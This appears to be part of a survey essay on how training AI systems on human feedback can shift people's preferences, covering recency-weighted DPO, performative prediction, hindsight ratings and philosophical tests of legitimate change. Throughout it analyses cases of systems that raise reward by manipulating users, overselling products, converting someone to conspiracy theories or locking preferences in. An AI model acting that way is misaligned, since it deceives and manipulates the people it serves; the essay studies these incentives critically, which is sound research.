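| Training | Engagement | Under starting preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
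| True dynamics, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| True dynamics, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Learned dynamics, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Learned dynamics, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The penalised recommenders were trained on the sum, so their higher sums are unsurprising. The more encouraging result is that training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on the true one. However, the penalty reduced engagement by 30% with true dynamics. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company might disagree.

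The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. When used to score the unpenalised recommender that had trained on it, it gave a sum of 7.17, more than double the true figure. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, but a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the harm.

Carroll and colleagues tested only simulated users because they needed to check their estimates against true preferences, which researchers can't look up in real people. They also designed these users so that some tastes made their choices easier to predict, which meant the recommender could perform better by shifting users toward those tastes. The assumed link between preferences and choices would be much harder to get right for real people. When the researchers assumed a moderately wrong link, the predictions were still nearly as good as the best possible. But someone who clicks to steer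 the recommender breaks the link in a different way, and a new recommender may lead people to preferences that no earlier one produced.

The penalty is conservative by design, so it also discourages good changes that are missing from the list of safe ones. For example, a music service would be penalized for teaching someone to enjoy opera. Whether natural change is the right standard is a question about values, so improving the simulation can't settle it.

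### Giving recent ratings more weight

Another approach is to accept that preferences move and try to keep up. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. They label each comparison with the time t at which someone made it, and minimise

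Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × (the usual DPO loss for that comparison)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison made 50 steps before the latest one counts for about 8% as much. At γ = 1, all comparisons count equally and the method is ordinary DPO.

The earlier model pooled the press officer's January and June answers and estimated a 55% chance that she would pick the short draft, when the true chance was 70% in January and 40% in June. If each answer loses half its weight every month, her January answers count for 1/32 as much as her June ones, and the estimate becomes 41%, close to the true June figure.

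The right value of γ depends on how much preferences drift. In the analysis by Son and colleagues, 1 − γ grows with the square root of the total drift, so four times as much drift requires forgetting old data twice as fast. Faster forgetting removes more stale data but also discards more data that is still good.

They tested the method on three artificial datasets. In one, the answers to questions about world affairs changed gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The new method predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In another, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the late labels. There, the gap reached 20 points when the switch came late and affected most of the data. With no drift, the new method and the others did equally well. Writing the date into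 each prompt made little difference.

These results show that the method can follow a change, but the researchers created every change themselves. In their third dataset, they also set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. They treat drift as the result of outside influences such as news or culture, and their formula doesn't depend on whether the learner caused it.

The press officer's fellow users shifted 9 points toward longer drafts, and an estimated 5 of those points came from the assistant's influence. Recency weighting would adjust the assistant to all 9, reinforcing a feedback loop in which it writes longer drafts partly because its earlier ones led people to want them.

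Freezing the January labels has the opposite fault of missing real changes in what people want. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that novices want different explanations once they become experts, and a static reward model can't reflect this. An assistant trained on a novice's preferences would keep explaining basic terms after that person had become an expert. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that a model trained on someone's earlier moral decisions may not fit their later ones.

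In some tasks, developers should let a system adapt to a change it has induced in people. In *LIMIT*, Christie and Losey (2023) built an interface that learns to guide people, for instance to a missing phone, with lights, sounds or vibrations. At first a person may go left when the interface means right. They soon notice and reinterpret the signal, so the early data reflect an interpretation they no longer use. Christie and Losey therefore make the system exponentially more likely to train on recent data. The interface caused the change, but the person still wants to find the phone and has become better at finding it.

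Forgetting can also be selective. If the press officer changes her mind about length, her old ratings still show how much she values accuracy, and discounting all of them loses that information. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that picks which of several chatbots' responses to show a user, then learns from the user's rating. Such systems track their uncertainty about each combination of features, and this uncertainty normally only shrinks as ratings come in. PEARL increases the uncertainty again when its prediction error exceeds its recent average for that user, but only for features like those of the misjudged response. The system then tries more varied responses with those features, without changing how it treats the others.

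In tests on PRISM ratings with artificially imposed drift, the method beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. Models that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from picking responses at random. The size of this loss depends on how much drift the experimenters imposed.

PEARL responds to unexpected feedback, which people give even when their preferences are stable. The user who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would trigger it repeatedly. The mechanism activates in about 40% of interactions, so it probably responds to a lot of ordinary inconsistency. It also can't distinguish a preference the system induced from one the user acquired elsewhere.

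Retraining quickly on fresh ratings might change raters' preferences less than retraining slowly. In the simple model in which rater and learner meet partway, a faster learner leaves the rater closer to her original preferences. But the learner in that model only moves towards the rater. If a learner can score better by changing the rater's preferences, fresh ratings could help it learn sooner how to do so.

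### Where repeated retraining settles

When developers retrain a model regularly, it may eventually stop changing, but this doesn't show that it has found what people want. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects someone to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

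Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using that model. A model θ_S is performatively stable if

θ_S minimises, over all θ, the average loss of θ on D(θ_S)

and a model θ_O is performatively optimal if

θ_O minimises, over all θ, the average loss of θ on D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the people it has already shaped, so retraining on their data returns the same model. To find the optimal model, a developer has to evaluate each candidate on people as that candidate would shape them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one for which the data it generates can't show that another model is better.

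Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a video site. Suppose viewers would like 70% of documentaries if they saw no predictions. The site displays its predicted chance that they will like each one, and every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises the percentage they actually like by 2 points. If the site predicts 70%, viewers like 74%. If it then retrains and predicts 74%, they like 74.8%. With repeated retraining, predictions and outcomes converge at 75%.

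In general, if the prediction is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.5 + μ + εθ, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the model with the lowest squared error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Here μ and ε are both 0.2.

| Model | Predicted | Liked | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on viewers left alone | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's prediction is 6 or 7 points too high, but it leads more viewers to like documentaries. An outcome is easier to predict the closer it is to certain, so the model is more accurate overall despite this error. "Optimal" therefore means best for the site's accuracy, and in this example the site becomes more accurate by making its viewers more predictable. This is an influence incentive, and it still exists with a stable model, which just influences viewers less than the incentive favors.

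*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from optimal, identifies conditions under which finding the optimum is tractable, and gives algorithms for doing so. These results are useful if the loss covers everything a developer cares about. When the loss is error in predicting a rater, the optimal model could be worse for the rater than a stable one.

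A developer correcting for induced preferences may want to predict the outcome that would have occurred without the system, rather than use either model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers this third target, which is 70% on the video site. If the developers knew the strength of the influence, they could subtract the 4 points that their own prediction had added to the observed 74% and predict 70% again. In the setting that the paper analyses, a predictor corrected in this way stays the same under retraining. But developers usually can't determine the strength of the influence from a log, so they would have to estimate it by experiment.

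Retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does settle if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data change little enough when the model changes. On the video site, each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining never settles, because the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. A developer would face the same cycle if users always wanted whatever the latest version had stopped offering.

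A developer can get round this by switching at random between models. In the example, using 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half gives an average squared error of 0.2601. The best single prediction for the same mixed data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so changing would gain almost nothing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously will reach such a stable mixture, even when people respond abruptly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable mixtures with exponentially fewer releases, which also exposes people to fewer experimental versions.

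The theory only partly applies to RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that a reward model affects its own future training data, because developers use it to train a policy and then collect judgments of that policy's responses. A reward model is stable if the next round leaves it unchanged. A small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, so the theory's guarantee that repeated training converges to a stable model doesn't apply.

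In that case, the data change because the responses do, even if the raters stay the same. On the video site, the viewers respond differently. D(θ) covers both cases, so a stable model doesn't show whether anyone's preferences have changed. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. A press officer who has spent six months with long drafts may react differently to January's assistant than she did in January, in which case there is no fixed D(θ) for retraining to settle on.

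### Ratings given in hindsight

Developers can also change when they ask for ratings. People often rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a system can get a good rating by raising their hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until after the consequences have been simulated. A chatbot advises a shopper, the shopper decides what to buy, and a second language model simulates what happens next. The evaluator compares two such conversations only after seeing the simulated outcomes. These outcomes depend on what the product is really like, not on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by overselling it.

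Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator during training, then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each participant shopped for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only from the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

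| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer either chatbot. The other rows show a large difference, and people were randomly assigned to the chatbots. This shows that hindsight can remove much of the reward for misleading people, at least when a single fact determines whether the advice was good.

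It is less informative about induced preferences, because the researchers told participants what to want, so the chatbot could not persuade anyone to care less about 8K resolution. Someone whose wants had changed, like Bob after his conversion, would be just as pleased in hindsight.

Waiting for real consequences could make this worse. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgments over longer periods, because a rating given on the spot can mislead when the results come later. This is a good argument when raters lack facts. If the press officer rates January's drafts in June, she knows which ones drew complaints from readers, but five more months of using the assistant may also have changed her preferences further. Simulating the consequences avoids the delay, but it only helps if the simulation is accurate.

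The developers could separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of exposure to the assistant by asking the press officer's colleagues who have never used it to rate the same drafts, with the readers' complaints attached. If they too preferred the long drafts, the press officer had probably learned something about her readers. If they preferred the short ones, the assistant might have changed her taste, or she and her colleagues might never have agreed about length.

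## Which of a person's changing preferences training should serve

Even if the colleagues' ratings show that the assistant changed the press officer's taste in length, the developers still have to decide whether to train on her new taste or her old one. Knowing what caused a preference isn't enough to decide whether to train on it.

Someone new to an exoskeleton prefers a weak push at first and a strong one after hours of practice. A rater who reads steadily better answers for a year starts rejecting ones she used to accept. Bob hated conspiracy theories until a recommender showed him some, and now he wants to see nothing else. Exposure to the system induced all three new preferences, and all three people would stand by them. Few people would keep the wearer on the first day's setting, but few would want the recommender to keep showing Bob conspiracy theories because he now asks for them.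 The rater is a harder case, because training on her old standard would produce answers she now finds poor, while training on her new one may only raise it again.

*Moral Change or Noise?* separates legitimate preference changes, which training should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. To tell them apart, developers need to understand how each change came about and have a view on what makes a change legitimate.

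### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

A person's "selves" are the versions of that person in each evaluation state they could reach. Let V_θ(π) be the total score of policy π if self θ judged every step. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest V_θ for every self. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original self gives the highest score to a policy that never shows conspiracy theories, while his converted self gives it to one that always shows them.

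In an ambiguous case, developers have to choose whose evaluation to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Why it seems right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | It often pays to change them |
| Final | The person at the end, judging everything | People refine their views over time | It pays to produce an easily pleased final self |
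| Initial | The person at the start, judging everything | Later changes of mind earn nothing | It can lock people in, or change them anyway |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | It leaves room for ordinary growth | It gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, using only policies that leave their natural course unchanged | It rules out influence | It may leave little except inaction |
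| Myopic | The current person, judging one step | The system can't plan to exploit a change | One step can be enough, as with clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One self that developers consider correct | If they are right, nothing else matters | They have to pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unanimous ("ParetoUD") | Every self, compared with inaction | No self ends up worse off | Inaction may be the only option |

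Standard RLHF resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, and the myopic one if each reply does.

The real-time objective can even favour influence that every self opposes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the changed self scores inaction 25 and influence 20, so both prefer inaction. The change lasts only while the system keeps influencing the person. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

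Someone might defend the real-time objective by saying that Bob's original self should have scored his conversion lower than −100 if he minded it so much. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match. The two selves could keep giving more extreme scores forever, and the scores would stop measuring how much either one cared.

### Derek the poet

Training a system on someone's initial preferences can still create an incentive to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with the case of Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

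Suppose Derek now scores each year as a poet at 10 and each year of his present life at 0, but once he is a poet, he scores each year as a poet at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences values ten years as a poet at 100 and ten years of his present life at 0. It therefore turns him into a poet and keeps him one, although he then scores those ten years at −100. His dislike of being a poet is a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted, and it adds nothing to the score the assistant is maximizing.

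Using Derek's natural preferences gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Under the real-time objective, which did badly with Bob, the assistant does not influence Derek.

Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes a different problem. From age 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. He asks whether the old desire still gives him a strong reason to write poems, and thinks most people would find that hard to believe. An assistant trained to serve the preferences he had at 24 would have kept urging him to write.

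### Lock-in

Lock-in happens when a system prevents someone's preferences from changing when they otherwise would have. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers fit their reward model, an assistant that serves his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he starts to lose interest, it will try to steer him back toward them. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because as long as the assistant succeeds, Bob will tell the developers that he is happy with what he sees.

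A system can also lock people into their current preferences by keeping experiences from them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game. The person starts out caring only about serving finished dishes, but doing any task makes them like it more, and putting a single onion in a pot would make them care about that task as much as serving. A robot that aims to satisfy their initial preferences has a reason to block them from the onions, even when adding one would raise the team's score.

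Training the press officer's assistant on her January ratings forever could have the same effect, because the assistant would never show her the kind of draft that might change her mind.

### What would have happened anyway

Using natural preferences avoids some of this, since people change without the system too. But developers again have to choose a baseline, because a recommender has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that the default they chose for their clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for a teaching system.

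A person's preferences may also develop badly without any intervention from the system. Kanwal and Tran accept a no-intervention baseline for limiting manipulation, but not where existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination.

Philosophers have a related worry about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Giving the fox no grapes would satisfy his preferences, but only because he had already given up on getting any. Martha Nussbaum has raised the same concern about women who accept poor food or schooling because they have never been able to expect better. A system that took their existing preferences as its standard would help keep them in that position.

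A learner can produce adaptive preferences too. If the assistant's short drafts always leave out a deadline, the press officer may decide that short summaries aren't worth having. The assistant's developers could test this by offering her short drafts that include every deadline. But adapting isn't always a mistake. Someone who gives up hope of playing professional football may come to love coaching, and still prefer it even if a club offered a playing contract.

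### A veto for every self

The unanimous objective sets two conditions. Every self must do at least as well as under inaction:

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(inaction) for every θ

The objective also rules out a policy if another one that meets this condition is better for one self and no worse for any other. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the objective allows the assistant to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

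Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always qualifies. Inaction always meets the first condition, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, since both careers are better for everyone. The objection is stronger in Bob's case, because any chance of showing him conspiracy theories lowers his original self's score, so only inaction qualifies.

The veto also extends to versions of a person that would exist only if the system created them. Suppose Bob would enjoy a daily digest of reliable news, but would hate it if the system converted him. The system is not allowed to send the digest, even if it would never have converted him.

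Any objective that uses only the scores and keeps Bob away from conspiracy theories would also keep him from piano practice he would hate at first and later love, because the two cases can have the same scores. Anyone who thinks an assistant should encourage him to practise needs a reason beyond the scores.

### Four tests of a legitimate change

The reason might be what the person thinks of the change or how it came about. The table applies four tests to the three opening cases.

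| Test | Exoskeleton wearer | Stricter rater | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would agree to it | Probably | Unclear | No |
| The later self is glad of it | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| It came through reasons or skill | Yes, if practice made the push more useful | Yes, if she now notices real faults | Doubtful, though he will have arguments |
| Nobody deceived the person | Yes | Yes | Depends on what he saw |

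### Asking the earlier self

A newcomer who finds a strong push uncomfortable would probably still agree to get used to it if it made walking easier. Bob would refuse, and the rater might hesitate because a higher standard would make her more discerning but harder to please.

The test can give the wrong answer when the person's earlier self is a poor judge. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, he might have refused to look at any evidence against his views. The test would then rule out honest attempts to change his mind.

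It is also unclear how long an earlier wish should bind. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that and order her some. Parfit, discussing past desires, notes that some are conditional on their own persistence, such as wanting to swim tonight only if you still feel like it then. The press officer's wish for short drafts is probably conditional in this way, but Alice's isn't, because she made her request in case she changed her mind. Developers could therefore ask people both what they prefer now and whether they would want that preference honoured after they had lost it.

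### Asking the later self

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for "nudges", ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any choices, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that, under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning.

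If Bob only had to say whether he is glad of his conversion, it would be approved. The idealised version might not approve it, because Bob would have to consider the evidence. But the idealised version does not protect against influence that changes someone's values rather than their beliefs. Pettigrew imagines a government nudging him to adopt a child when he would rather remain child-free. Once he loved the child, he would be glad of the nudge, but only because it had changed what he valued.

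Expecting to be glad of a choice later can even be a bad reason to make it. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. She should wait, even though she would love a child conceived now and wouldn't wish for a different one.

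An obvious fix is to ask the person both before and after their preferences change. That would rule out the nudge to adopt and Bob's conversion, but Pettigrew argues that it has other problems. According to Carroll and colleagues, he would instead ask people at both times for an overall judgement that gives some weight to what they value at other times.

This fits the approach of Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book that treats a person as a collective of selves with different values and combines their evaluations. Suppose Derek's present self gets weight w and his poet self gets 1 − w. Each year of poetry is then worth

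10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10

so the assistant should encourage him only if w is above a half. The difficulty is choosing w. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent.

Parfit objects to giving present and future values equal weight, using an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he gave both sets of values equal weight, he would have to act partly on ideals he now considers worthless. Parfit argues that equal weighting is irrational when a desire rests on a judgement about what is worth wanting. The objection has less force for a taste in summary length, which involves no ideal.

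### Reasons, skill and honesty

The third test is how the change happened. Someone who gives up a preference after learning a relevant fact or gaining a new ability seems to have changed in the right way. Kanwal and Tran report from their own earlier research that mistaken theories about learning can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences. Although the new preferences are induced, training a tutor on the old ones would be odd.

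The exoskeleton wearer's new preference passes the test only if practice made the stronger push more useful, not just more familiar. A preference that came from familiarity alone would fail, although it does no harm. Parfit's lost interest in poetry would fail too, because it didn't come from a new judgement. The test is therefore too strict if developers treat every preference that fails it as illegitimate.

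The test can also be too easy to pass. Bob will have plenty of arguments, and in the choice-blindness experiment people justified choices they had never made. Developers therefore have to judge which reasons are good, which they had hoped to avoid by deferring to the person.

Ruling out deception seems less controversial, but it could miss cases in which nobody lies. A recommender can convert Bob with posts by people who sincerely believe them. It can also mislead with true stories alone, for example by showing someone every local burglary and never mentioning that burglaries are falling. Kanwal and Tran propose a stricter rule, under which the beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not be expected to become less factually accurate, whoever is responsible. This rule would cover both cases, provided someone can reliably establish the facts.

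It would miss influence that doesn't work through beliefs. In the four-week trial, warm chatbots increased people's desire for AI companionship without seeming to mislead them about how useful the chatbots were. The fox in the sour grapes fable also changes his preference without anyone deceiving him about the grapes available.

### Leaving people alone or helping them change

Because every test is open to objection, developers might prefer a system that avoids changing people at all. Many people would agree. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users, more than opposed any other behaviour. Some wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human", and others worried about bias from designers, companies or governments. They were objecting to open persuasion, so it's uncertain how they would feel about a gradual,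 unintended shift in taste.

The worry about who decides is serious, because a company that earns more when its users' preferences change is badly placed to judge whether the change is good for them. A rule against influencing preferences at least prevents the company from using the supposed benefit to users as an excuse.

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable, because any design makes some things easier to do and therefore easier to want. They add that societies change preferences deliberately, through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. People pay tutors and therapists partly to change what they want, and an exoskeleton that kept its wearer's preferences fixed from the first day would be a poor device. The reply shows that "no influence" is a poor standard, but not that any particular influence is acceptable.

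People usually know that a tutor or therapist is trying to change them, and have often asked for it. Respondents in the survey made similar exceptions, such as accepting that an AI might sound human if someone asked it to. Asking for a change removes much of the objection about agency, but can't cover side effects that nobody foresaw, such as the press officer's new taste in length.

For those, Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move people. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline. They require

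Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget and δ is meant to limit the speed of change. But Δ(t) is the whole gap at time t, so δ limits how far the person ends up from the baseline, not how fast they get there. The budget has an odd effect too. If the assistant shifts its users by 1 point and the shift lasts, it uses up a budget of 10 in ten months, even if nothing more changes. Limiting the increase in Δ from one step to the next would fit the stated aim better. Either way, the limits would restrict a good tutor as much as a bad influence, and Kanwal and Tran leave the size of both limits open.

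The developers of the press officer's assistant could also ask her. They could tell her that the assistant has probably moved its users towards longer drafts, show her good examples of both lengths, and ask which she wants it to learn to write. The assistant would still have influenced her answer, but she would at least know that when she gave it.
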